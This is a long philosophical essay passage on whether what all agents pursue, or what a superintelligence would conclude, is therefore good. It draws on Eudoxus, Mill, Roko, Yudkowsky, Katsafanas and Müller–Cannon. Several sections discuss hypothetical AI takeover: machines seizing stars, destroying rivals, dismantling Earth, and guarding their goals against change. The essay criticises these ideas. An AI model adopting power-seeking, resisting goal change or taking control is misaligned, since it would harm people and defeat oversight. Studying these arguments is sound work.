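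Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the claim that he wanted to surrender human free will absurd. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He opposes handing government over to AI, but often favours letting it drive cars or design drugs. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a longer statement in which he compares government by AI with autocracy. He thinks autocracy would be wrong even if it made better or faster decisions, as its defenders have long claimed. His objection is moral, so he could keep it even if he came to believe that a handover was certain.

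An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" answered the critics of handover in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*. Roon wrote that handing over is easy to oppose in principle, but that for decades dealing with the future "machine world" has been the best predictor of any organisation's success, and that organisations with other goals end up serving the machine world. If this is true, it helps to explain why a handover might happen without anyone deciding that it should. It would also be a case of Alexander's lake, in which each organisation gains by doing what its members may collectively regret. Popper would have asked why this kind of success should decide whose side to take.

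Mowshowitz himself opposes a handover but doubts that the companies have a stable alternative. He thinks the only way to avoid a handover without causing something as bad is not to build superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also rejected a handover that month, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he urged the industry to reconsider its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. If Mowshowitz is right, a handover depends on someone deciding to build superintelligence, so its likelihood can't justify that decision.

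## Whether what every agent would pursue is therefore good

If roon is right, organisations with very different purposes all end up working with the machines, because the machines help with almost any purpose. Some people go further and hold that if every agent would pursue something, whatever its other goals, then that thing is good. The idea is much older than computers, and one of its earliest defenders used it to argue that pleasure is good.

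### What all creatures seek

In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports an argument by Eudoxus of Cnidus, a mathematician and astronomer of the fourth century BC. Eudoxus observed that all creatures, rational and irrational, seek pleasure. He thought that each creature finds what is good for it, just as it finds its own food, and concluded that pleasure, which is good for all of them and which all of them seek, is the good. According to Aristotle, people believed this mainly because of Eudoxus's character, since he seemed too self-controlled to be making excuses for a love of pleasure.

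Some philosophers objected that what all creatures seek might not be good. Aristotle dismisses this, saying that what everyone believes is true and that anyone who rejects this evidence will hardly find anything more convincing. He admits that the objection might have some force if only unthinking creatures sought pleasure, but intelligent ones seek it too.

The comparison with food is the best part of Eudoxus's case. A deer's appetite is good evidence of what nourishes deer, because deer that preferred poisonous plants left few descendants. But an appetite is reliable only while some connection like this ties it to what is good for the animal. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologists Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats an hour a day with two levers, one for food and one that sent a small electric current to the brain. Some rats spent so much of the hour pressing the lever for the current that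 they starved.

Agreement about what to pursue is evidence of goodness only if goodness helps to explain the agreement. It doesn't help to explain agreement about convergent means, which are things useful for almost any goal. Agents want energy because it is useful, and they would want it just as much if it were worthless in itself. Suppose the probability of their agreeing is 0.95 whether or not energy is good in itself. Bayes's rule then multiplies the odds that energy is good in itself by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so learning of the agreement should not change them.

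Eudoxus also argued that pleasure improves any other good, as when somebody enjoys acting justly. Aristotle replied that this shows only that pleasure is one good among others, since any good is better when combined with another. Plato had used the same reasoning to show that pleasure isn't the good, because a pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it. So an argument from universal pursuit might succeed and still identify only one good among many. Anyone who took all their goals from what every agent pursues would need a further reason to ignore the other goods.

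### From "desired" to "desirable"

John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the only proof that an object is visible is that people actually see it, and likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. G. E. Moore thought this was a plain mistake, because "visible" means "able to be seen", while "desirable" means "ought to be desired". Many people desire revenge, which shows that it can be desired but doesn't settle whether it ought to be.

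Mill's defenders point out that he called desire "evidence" of what is desirable, and that he had warned earlier in the book that nobody can strictly prove a claim about ultimate ends. On their reading, he meant that people can find out what is worth wanting only by consulting what they want, just as they can find out what is visible only by looking. Desire can mislead, as sight can, and Mill gave more weight to the preferences of people who had tried both of the pleasures they were comparing.

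This defence makes the argument respectable, but it also limits what counts as evidence, because Mill was asking what people desire as an end. Most people book a filling because they want healthy teeth, so their bookings aren't evidence that drilling is good in itself. Likewise, a survey showing that every mind wants energy as a means wouldn't count, by Mill's test, as evidence that energy is good in itself.

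Mill next argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness therefore a good to everyone taken together. Critics compare this to arguing that since each player wants to be captain, the team wants everybody to be captain. In a letter of 1868, Mill explained that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, B's is a good, and C's is a good, then their sum must be a good. This simpler argument is much more plausible, but it works only for goods that add up. One person's happiness usually leaves room for another's, but power over a rival doesn't leave room for the rival to have the same power.

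Mill also noticed that means can turn into ends. People originally want money only for what it will buy, but misers come to want it for itself, and he thought the same happens with power and fame. In his view, money then becomes part of the miser's happiness and is good in the same way as any other part. This explains how a convergent means could acquire value of its own, but only for someone capable of being happy.

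### Universal instrumental values

In 2008 the blogger Roko proposed to turn means into ends on a much larger scale. He was building on Omohundro's work on the drives of goal-seeking machines, though he said he had reached a related idea about civilisations independently. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Agents pursue much the same means, whatever their final goals are.
2. Values based on these means are therefore less arbitrary than values based on the final goals of some particular person or species.
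3. So we ought to adopt these means as our final goals.

Roko wrote I(U) for whatever is instrumentally valuable to an agent with utility function U. If R is the number of living people with red hair, I(R) includes progress in physics, engineering and economics, because a more advanced civilisation can support more redheads. If Z is the number of prayers people say to Zeus, I(Z) includes progress for the same reason. He thought even a civilisation devoted to paperclips would need progress. Progress depends on creativity, and nobody can predict where the next creative idea will come from. So Roko also counted freedom and diversity as instrumentally valuable, reasoning that people who all think alike are less creative.

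He contrasted his values with philosophers' lists, such as William Frankena's, which includes life, health, pleasure, happiness, truth and knowledge. Such lists seemed to him to depend too much on what humans happen to care about. He also thought that critics had underrated the drives of self-preservation, acquisition, efficiency and creativity. In his view, these describe the best aspects of human civilisation, though not the best behaviour for an individual. He thought most people would like a civilisation that acquired more energy and space, worked harder to survive, wasted less and created more.

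Richard Hollerith had been working longer on a similar idea, under the name "goal system zero". An agent with this goal system has two main tasks. One is to make whatever process carries out its goals more secure and robust, which would probably mean sending machines out from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light and building the capacity for vast computations. The other is to refine its model of reality, mostly through physics and cosmology.

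There is a modest case for such a programme. Someone who doesn't yet know what is worth wanting can sensibly survive, learn and keep their options open until they find out, much as a student with no career in mind may study mathematics because it is useful in many careers. But security and knowledge of physics are still means to a goal that the agent hopes to discover, and if it never discovers one, its expansion across the galaxy will have served no purpose.

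### Driving with no destination

Yudkowsky answered Roko in the essay "Invisible Frameworks". He published it on 22 August 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, a later notice inviting forum readers to discuss it again.

Yudkowsky first objects to the word "universal". For any act, such as pressing a green button, some possible mind has a utility function that just forbids it, so there is no act that all possible minds would perform. Roko could settle for acts that most minds would perform, and Yudkowsky allows that a large majority would probably press a button that gave them free energy.

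Deciding what "most" minds would pursue requires a weighting over possible minds, and different weightings give different moral conclusions. In a simple case, there are only two kinds of mind: expanders, which want as much of something as possible, and homebodies, which want one small thing and dislike disturbing anything else. Taking free energy passes a two-thirds threshold if expanders get 80 per cent of the weight, but not if they get 40 per cent. Counting only the minds that actually exist would avoid having to choose a weighting, but then a machine could change what is right by copying itself a trillion times.

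Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that a means has no value without an end to serve. In an earlier essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he describes someone who wants chocolate and takes the car keys to drive to the supermarket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so there is no longer any point in driving or in having the keys. Roko's rule implies that travel should be a final goal because nearly every agent finds it useful, and therefore that people should drive around even with no destination.

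He adds that promoting a means in this way counts the same value twice. Suppose chocolate is worth 10, the shop next door certainly has some, and a shop across town has some with probability 0.9. Walking next door scores 10 and driving across town scores 9. That 9 already includes the value of driving as a means to chocolate. If the agent gives driving a further 5 points for its own sake, driving scores 14, and the agent drives across town even though it is less likely to get chocolate there.

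A sympathetic reader suggested that Roko had noticed something true about people, who often enjoy the means as well as the end. Many would feel that something was missing if they achieved every goal instantly and without effort. Driving, for example, can be fun for a while. But this is Mill's point about the miser again. Driving is worthwhile here because somebody enjoys it, regardless of how many other minds travel.

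Yudkowsky thought it revealing that Roko hadn't proposed driving, because Roko had no fixed procedure for including creativity on the list but not driving. He accused Roko of "anthropomorphic optimism", the habit of expecting an inhuman process to produce results that humans would like. Freedom is a doubtful item for the same reason. A paperclip civilisation of many separate thinkers might need to leave them free, but a single machine could generate a wide variety of designs without leaving anyone free.

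Another reader pointed out that destroying all agents with different goals would help with nearly any goal, yet killing one's political opponents isn't generally right. Somebody replied that animals rarely do this to members of their own species, because fighting takes a lot of effort and they usually have better uses for their time. That is a fair correction, but it implies that the convergent policy is to destroy rivals whenever doing so is easy enough, and a superintelligence might find it very easy.

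Yudkowsky seems to have cared most about the objection that Roko's reason would move hardly any agents. A paperclip maximiser that learned that most agents find travel useful would still value travel only as far as it leads to paperclips. Years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had denied that convergence gives a subgoal "magical powers" in any particular goal system.

In "Invisible Frameworks", Yudkowsky concedes that Roko's question is objective in one sense. Once somebody fixes the weighting and the categories, the number of agents that pursue something doesn't depend on who counts them. But the same is true of the amount of health in a region, or of whether 91 is prime, which would matter to imaginary creatures who care only about piling pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. Roko could easily see that the pebble-sorters' question was optional. He didn't see that his own was too,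 because he investigated only the answer and took the question's importance for granted, which is the "invisible framework" of the title.

Protecting one's final goals is among the means that agents are supposed to converge on. An agent that consults the list of these means before adopting it will therefore find that nearly every agent avoids replacing its final goals with new ones.

One commenter tried to repair the rule by counting only the agents who already accept it. In this version, something is moral if a large majority of those agents consider it moral. No member of the group can then dismiss an argument based on the rule. But the commenter noticed that the rule doesn't determine what they will agree on. Whether they all start out approving of kindness or of torture, what they approve of is moral under the rule, and they have no reason to change their minds.

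### Power for whom

A commenter named Carl had raised a separate problem on Roko's blog. In his example, agent X wants as much suffering as possible and agent Y wants as much pleasure as possible. Each has good reason to become powerful, but each wants power to go to agents like itself. Neither favours power as such, and both would accept less total power in the world if that suited their ends.

Suppose, for example, that agents X and Y have amounts of power x and y, and that X's score, which measures how far it gets its way, is x − y. If both have 10, the total power is 20 and X's score is 0. If X has 5 and Y has none, the total is only 5, but X's score is 5. X therefore prefers the second situation, even though three quarters of the power has disappeared.

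Roko replied that his wording had been ambiguous and that he had meant "the right thing to do" is the same for a very large set of agents, each considered in isolation. This answers the charge that he had predicted harmony, but it doesn't give the agents a shared goal, because "get more power" describes a different outcome for each agent who follows it.

Kant mocked the same confusion in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. Some people thought that because everyone desires happiness, this desire could serve as a law for everyone. Kant compared the result to a remark attributed to King Francis I of France about his rival for Milan, the Emperor Charles V: what my brother Charles wants, I want too. Eudoxus's argument has a similar weakness, since each animal seeks its own pleasure rather than every animal's.

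A bridge premise has to determine which future ought to happen, and a future in which X is powerful is different from one in which Y is powerful. If the fact that every agent pursues power made both futures good, the premise would imply that both ought to happen, but they can't both happen.

### Roko's defence and his concession

Roko defended himself by reconstructing what he took to be Yudkowsky's reasoning. On this reasoning, a moral theory is objectively right only if every possible computer program would accept it, and because some possible program answers "I disagree" to everything, no moral theory is objectively right. Roko rejected this definition of "objectively right". He thought that other criteria, rooted in reality, might single out some sets of values as special, and he suggested calling those values "objectively canonical" instead.

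Roko was correct that universal persuasion is a bad test. The stubborn program also rejects 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody gives up arithmetic because of that. But this hardly weakens Yudkowsky's argument, since he didn't accept the test either. He thought health and happiness really are worth pursuing, even though some minds could never come to care about them. He brought up the unpersuaded minds because Roko's own argument depended on what most minds do.

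A set of values may be "canonical" in the sense that some criterion picks it out uniquely, but that alone does not give anyone a reason to adopt it. Hydrogen is the lightest element, and it does not follow that the universe ought to contain more hydrogen. To supply a reason, one would have to show that what the criterion measures is worth caring about.

After long thought, Roko agreed that the criticism was largely correct. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference about what is valuable, and a person can reject it like any other. He now called the concept of objective morality nonsense. He thought the concept of canonical values could probably be saved, but he no longer saw why anyone should care. He still considered the exercise useful because it made precise an attitude common among transhumanists (people who hope to transform the human condition through technology),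 which he called "techno-worship". If his version failed, the criticism applied to that attitude too.

He had never meant the idea as a design for machines. He preferred to give a first superintelligence the values people already have, and thought any brand-new philosophy, including his own, was far too dangerous to use.

The attitude has persisted since his concession. In a recent online discussion, a defender of Nick Land argued that a universe of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are dead residue, whereas a universe organised around growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can generate new value. That may be a good reason to want more intelligence, but it makes intelligence a means again, and the defender still has to say what the value is.

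### An aim that nobody can act without

Roko did not show that any one agent has reason to pursue what most agents pursue. Constitutivists try to supply such a reason by looking for an aim that a creature must have to act at all. Katsafanas (2013), in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, describes constitutivism as the view that we can derive substantive conclusions about what to do from an account of what action is.

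Someone who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate isn't playing chess, even badly. Aiming at checkmate is part of what makes something a game of chess, and it also sets a standard for playing well. Constitutivists think action works the same way, except that nobody can stop acting and do something else. The philosopher David Velleman proposed that every action aims at self-knowledge, meaning knowledge of what one is doing. Katsafanas, drawing on Nietzsche, proposes that every action aims at power.

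Katsafanas uses "power" to mean seeking out resistance to one's ends and overcoming it, which needn't involve dominating anyone. A climber who could take a cable car to the summit goes up the rock face because the difficulty is part of what she wants. Katsafanas traces this to drives, such as hunger or aggression, which aim at their own expression and use particular objects only as occasions for it. A desire for a certain sandwich ends when one has eaten it, but a drive keeps finding new objects, which he thinks involves looking for resistance. Since all human action comes from drives, in his view, all human action aims at power.

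If he is right, the norm has the features Roko wanted. *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* explains that, in his terms, a norm is universal if it applies to all agents, and authoritative if it applies to them regardless of their particular preferences, goals and characters.

Katsafanas also argues that agents must seek as much power as they can. Silk, in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, his review of the book of that name, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

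1. In any action, one aims to approve of what one is doing, given full information about what caused it.
2. The will to power is among the causes of every action.
3. So by acting at all, one becomes committed to approving of the will to power.
4. Someone who approves of an aim can't justifiably decline to pursue it to the fullest extent.
5. So by acting at all, one becomes committed to seeking as much power as possible.

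Silk doubts the step to 3, because approving of an action doesn't require approving of everything that caused it. A woman can be glad that she gave money to a hospital while regretting that she did it out of vanity. Silk also imagines someone who aims to help the neediest person in the world, not knowing that this person is his arch enemy Bert. It seems wrong to say that he aims to help Bert. In the same way, someone who aims to approve of whatever caused their action may not be aiming to approve of the will to power, even if the will to power was the cause. As for step 4, a person can reasonably approve of earning money without wanting to earn as much as possible.

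The claim that every action aims at power is no easier to accept. *The Nietzschean Self*, a review of Katsafanas's next book, calls it "rather incredible". Watching a bad sitcom doesn't look like a search for resistance. Katsafanas answers that the viewer has to follow the programme, stay upright on the couch and resist desires to do other things. Silk replies that the viewer might be lying down, happy to doze off, and that a person can meet resistance without wanting it.

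Katsafanas says that actions that seem even easier, such as moving a pen, usually belong to some larger project, like writing a paper, in which people do look for challenges. But as Silk notes, everybody takes on some challenge in life. If a small act inherits the aims of any larger activity it belongs to, then every act aims at power simply because it is part of a life, which makes the claim too easy to establish.

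Silk finds a further difficulty in how Katsafanas ranks power against other values. Katsafanas says that a value gives someone reasons only if it doesn't conflict with the will to power. He also says that other values can sometimes outweigh power, so that a person has most reason not to hold a hand in a fire, however much resistance that would involve. But self-preservation and power favour opposite actions in this case, so they conflict by his definition, and self-preservation should give no reason at all. Silk suggests that Katsafanas could count a value as conflicting only if it clashes with power often enough. A repair like this may work, but its details could change which values survive.

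### Agents and shmagents

These objections concern whether action has the aim Katsafanas describes. Huddleston (2016) raises this doubt in *Normativity and the will to power*, and also questions what would follow if action did have that aim. The best-known version of the second doubt is in David Enoch's 2006 article "Agency, Shmagency".

Enoch grants for the sake of argument that nothing counts as an action unless it has a certain aim. He then imagines someone who accepts this and claims to be a "shmagent" rather than an agent, doing things that closely resemble actions but lack that aim. The shmagent asks, "Why should I care about being an agent?" A chess player has reason to seek checkmate only if there is reason to play chess, or at least to play this game. If agency is similar, the constitutivist needs a reason to be an agent, and the definition of agency can't provide it.

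Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls under agency, since a person who plays chess, builds a house or runs a bank is also acting. Second, agency covers even the question of whether to remain an agent. Someone can decide whether to play chess without already playing it, and for reasons unrelated to checkmate, but anyone who asks whether there is reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do. Even a person who decides to end their own agency, for example by suicide, carries out the decision as an agent. Ferrero concludes that the shmagent cannot ask the question from outside agency.

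This is a good answer if the shmagent is a person taking part in a conversation. Enoch replies that the objection doesn't need anyone to be a shmagent. People who can't help being agents may still wonder whether the aims built into agency deserve the authority that constitutivists give them. A man who could never stop playing chess might still regret every game, so the fact that an aim is unavoidable doesn't show that it is worth having.

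Enoch seems to have a stronger argument than Ferrero about power. A thin aim, such as acting for some reason or other, is hard to question without relying on it. But one can easily deliberate about whether overcoming resistance matters, and a contented sitcom viewer may conclude that it doesn't. Ferrero's defence of the general strategy leaves open whether power is the aim that agents can't escape.

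### Whether the norm would bind a squiggle maximiser

Suppose a squiggle maximiser could turn every star into squiggles at once, without effort or opposition, by pressing a button. It would press the button, because its utility function assigns no value to difficulty. If pressing the button is an action, some actions don't aim at power in Katsafanas's sense, and the norm isn't universal. If it isn't an action, the machine is a real shmagent, and the norm doesn't apply to it. Katsafanas could accept either result, since his argument from drives is about human beings.

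Ferrero's reply doesn't help much here either, because it only works against someone who asks for a reason. The machine can calculate which act leads to the most squiggles without asking whether it ought to make them.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation are not agents governed by norms, however closely their behaviour resembles an agent's. It compares them to a recording of courtroom testimony, which can reproduce everything a witness says, although only the witness has a duty to tell the truth. The comparison fits a program that repeats moral language better than it fits a machine that plans, adapts and takes over solar systems. But if the argument is right, a squiggle maximiser is not an agent, so what it pursues is no evidence about what every agent pursues.

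Suppose the norm does bind the machine. It would then have a reason to look for opposition, and by this standard would do better to capture a defended star than an undefended one. Imagine that an easy method yields 1,000 squiggles and a hard one, against a determined rival, yields 900. The easy method is better for the machine's own goal, but the hard one is better by the standard of power. Katsafanas allows other values to outweigh power in particular cases, so the right choice depends on weights that his theory doesn't clearly supply. The machine might also have a reason to keep some people alive as opponents worth beating. The people who fought it would satisfy the norm just as well as it did, so an onlooker couldn't use the norm to decide whose victory to hope for.

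In the theorems on convergent means, "power" has a different sense, the ability to achieve a range of goals. A machine that valued this kind of power for its own sake would have a reason not to make squiggles, because matter and energy used for squiggles are no longer available for anything else. It would collect stars, build defences and put off using what it had collected. It would probably still dismantle the Earth, so the people living there would be no better off. But if it then turned everything it owned into squiggles, it would have gone wrong by either standard of power, because it would have no fuel left to use and nobody left to overcome.

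## Whether a superintelligence would discover what is right

Katsafanas wanted a norm that an agent accepts simply by acting. People who expect a superintelligence to behave well usually base that expectation on its knowledge instead. On this view, people should trust a superintelligence about ethics much as a child who can't follow a proof may reasonably trust a mathematician who can.

This bridge premise treats what the machine does as evidence of what is right, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature. It has four steps:

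1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find them.
3. An agent that found them would be motivated to follow them.
4. An agent with that motivation could act on it, and its actions would determine what happens.

Error theorists, subjectivists and relativists deny step 1. Someone can accept moral truths and still deny step 2, for example by holding that a mind which has never felt pain can't understand what is bad about it. Externalists deny step 3, because they hold that people can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling any inclination to do it. Motivational internalists hold that such a judgement always brings some motivation, but step 3 requires enough motivation to outweigh the machine's other desires. A machine with a weak desire to spare people and a much stronger desire to make squiggles will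 make squiggles. People who expect many machines to compete deny step 4, since a machine that acts well may lose to one that doesn't.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the first three steps together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He remarks on how benign the universe would be if they were true, since the laws of nature would both allow matter to become intelligent and guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent matter would try to make the world better.

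Two recent papers show how easily the third step goes unnoticed. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with them whatever its designers want. But the paper also says that moral agents can break moral laws, as people often do, so moral agency doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that if there are discoverable moral facts, superintelligent systems are much more likely than humans to discover them, and even more likely to act on them. The claim about discovery is plausible, but it doesn't imply the claim about action, since a corrupt judge may know the law better than anyone else in the courtroom and still ignore it.

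### Yudkowsky's early argument

Yudkowsky once believed that a superintelligence would do what was right, though he now uses paperclips to illustrate the opposite view. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, he assumed that moral questions have unique answers that don't depend on the observer or on human opinion. He justified this by arguing that if the assumption was false, he had no true reason not to do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if it was true.

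Yudkowsky's correspondent asked how he could assume that the answer would be welcome, since life might turn out to be bad. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew, but that it would be good without qualification for a superintelligence to find out and act accordingly. The correspondent also pointed out that right and wrong might vary between observers. This would fall between one answer for everybody and no answer at all, since a person could still be wrong by the standard that applied to them. Yudkowsky accepted this, but didn't think any such possibility was plausible enough to count heavily against building a superintelligence.

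Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role was to become or create its successors. A reader who later asked *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?* wrote that Yudkowsky had concluded the meaning of life was the singularity, when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human intelligence.

He reconstructs the reasoning behind this view in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let G be how much better it would be, in that case, to build a superintelligence than not to build one. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so the choice makes no difference. Then

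expected advantage of building = p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = pG

If G is positive, so is the advantage, however unlikely it is that life has a meaning. The young Yudkowsky thought G was positive because humans had argued about the meaning of life for so long without an answer that they probably needed a superintelligence to find one. To the objection that the machine would wipe out humanity, he replied that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the critic had no basis for objecting.

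This answer leaves out the possibility that wiping out humanity is wrong and the machine does it anyway, in which case G is negative. Yudkowsky says he overlooked this because he thought of "should" as a sort of pure compulsion, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had assumed without noticing that this compulsion was what people mean by "right". He also found a mistake in how he had used utility. The meaningless case drops out of the sum because all its outcomes have equal utility, whether that utility is zero or 100, so the calculation had nothing to do with meaning.

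In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on the same website, he traces his change of mind to a thought he had in 2000, that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could have replied that it wouldn't be right to respect their wishes in a meaningless world. But these people would have a motive to oppose his project, and their opposition would matter even if life had meaning. He was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would presumably prefer to stay alive whether or not life had meaning.

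Some illustrative numbers show how much this changes. With p = 0.1 and G = 10, the advantage of building is 1. If people would also lose 5 units of what they care about in the case where life has no meaning, it becomes

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5

Yudkowsky set out to design a fallback morality for the machine to use if pure reason gave it no goals. He thinks this work changed his mind more than the objection did. For the first time, he had to think about morality in terms a programmer could write down, without appealing to a mysterious essence of rightness.

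A reader who once held the same view gave a related reason for abandoning it. A programmer can't write a search for objective morality without specifying what would count as finding it, just as a search for prime numbers needs a test for being prime. One can reply that people often look for things they can't define, and that a machine might learn to do so from examples. But then what the machine finds will depend on the examples as well as on its intelligence.

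### Hume, Kant and Future Tuesdays

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers connected these questions to a much older dispute. Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, not even beliefs about what is good, because action also requires a desire. Kant thought that reason can show people what they ought to do and move them to do it. According to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, he observes that if Hume was right, intelligence won't provide good values, so designers will have to supply them. If Kant was right, designers will have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but those values will improve as the machine becomes more rational.

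Kant's view supports the bridge premise only if his tests rule out making squiggles. Under his best-known test, a person may act on a principle only if they could will that everyone act on it. Thieves fail because they rely on other people to respect property. A squiggle maximiser would seem to pass, since it would want everyone to make squiggles. Kant also required agents to treat every rational being as an end and never merely as a means, which would forbid dismantling people for their atoms. But this requirement would protect people only if a machine could see why it should accept it.

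A participant in the discussion under the summary suggested another way a machine might improve its values. If its instructions implied that paperclips were infinitely valuable, a reflective machine might consider what its makers meant. They wanted paperclips to make a profit, and wanted a profit because of other things they cared about. By tracing these reasons back, the machine might arrive at values that people would endorse. Another participant replied that people value friendship because evolution made them that way, but they don't adopt evolution's "purposes" as their own. This reply holds for a machine that simply has paperclips as its final goal. It is weaker for a machine designed to treat its instructions as evidence of what its makers wanted, but that machine's good behaviour would come from its design.

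Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Kant was right about reason, because the thesis concerns intelligence, not rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, and Bostrom sees no need to disagree. The man could still be superb at planning. For example, he could find a surgeon, compare prices and book his operation for a Tuesday. Similarly, a machine could be superb at achieving its goals yet insensitive to reasons that any fully rational being would recognise.

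Bostrom applies the same point to moral truths. Even if anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them, a machine that is good at planning might lack a faculty needed to understand them fully. It might also have desires strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs produced, or a mind so alien that it contained nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, but the bridge premise requires only that intelligent minds are usually good. Someone can believe that doctors usually know a lot about nutrition while admitting that an excellent doctor might know nothing about it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI make a similar mistake in the other direction, defending the claim that an intelligent machine could have bad goals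 and then reasoning as if they had shown that it probably will.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the thesis more directly, as Land did. It argues that the separation of intelligence from values is an assumption of classical decision theory, which uses independent variables for what an agent knows and what it wants. It concludes that a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic. Knowledge and values may well develop together in real minds. But a wolf's knowledge of hunting and its values also developed together, and the wolf still doesn't value the deer's welfare. This connection would support the bridge premise only if it led towards the right values.

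### Asking whether the goal is worth having

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, gave what is probably the best argument that a superintelligence would question a goal like making squiggles. Their target is a standard argument for the danger of AI:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
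3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival.

They think "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, which would make the argument invalid. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it, while in premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has.

Using general intelligence throughout would avoid the ambiguity, but Müller and Cannon then doubt premise 2. People can examine their goals on ethical grounds and change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might eventually see that there are better things to do. A more intelligent mind should be able to do this too. Using instrumental intelligence throughout would also avoid the ambiguity, but it makes premise 1 doubtful. Today's best chess programs threaten nobody, because they calculate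 only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to realise that electricity, banks and its opponent's health also affect its chances of winning.

Müller and Cannon call this widening the "frame" of a problem, and they think it is typical of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine an improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such machines assume it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but they don't expect it to consider that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon find no good reason to think it could do the first but not the second.

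Häggström answers that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider it, or in the sense that the machine can conclude it is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought that humans can, including the thought that keeping promises is better than breaking them. But greater intelligence makes it harder to believe false things. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, so a very intelligent machine would reject the claim that it is.

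Müller and Cannon could reply that "better" doesn't mean that. Häggström tries defining it instead as fewer violations of the Ten Commandments, or as a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might agree that killing everybody is worse in both senses, and do it anyway because it cares only about Go. He accepts that an objective morality with the power to motivate would change this, but he doubts that there is one.

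He also gives an example in which reflection does change a machine's goal. A more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive adopts its goal. If the captive refuses, it will destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds. The captive calculates that giving in will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The new goal may be better than the old one, but the captive adopted it because of the threat. A captor that wanted squiggles could have made a similar offer, so the ability to revise a final goal isn't the same as moral insight.

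Häggström admits that part of his case is circular. When an opponent asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't simply realise that ecosystems matter more, he replied that a machine which did so would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. But this assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind, which the Tall Order calls into question. He concludes that the Tall Order might be true, which lowers the risk from AI without eliminating it.

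Neither side settles step 3. Müller and Cannon give good reason to expect a widely intelligent machine to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, but they don't show that it would care about the answer. They acknowledge this gap, and say only that anyone who relies on it would have to explain how moral insight without motivation is possible. People who know they should give more to charity but don't are a familiar example of such insight, though internalists would say that these people feel at least a slight pull to give.

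Even if a superintelligence found moral truths and acted on them, people might not survive. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome. Bostrom has considered that, if only pleasure mattered, a morally perfect machine might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. That would include human brains, which aren't very efficient at producing pleasure. As a compromise, he suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and using the other hundred billion or so galaxies for pleasure. Someone who accepts the bridge premise can't reject these outcomes just because people would dislike them.

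### Whether different minds would converge

Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a range of possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine that reflects on its final goal could end up with almost any goal, whereas if the Tall Order is true, every such machine would end up with the same one. Between these extremes, there could be several goals that reflection leads to, with each machine ending up with the one closest to its starting goal. A machine's final goal would then be the product of reflection but would still depend on its starting goal.

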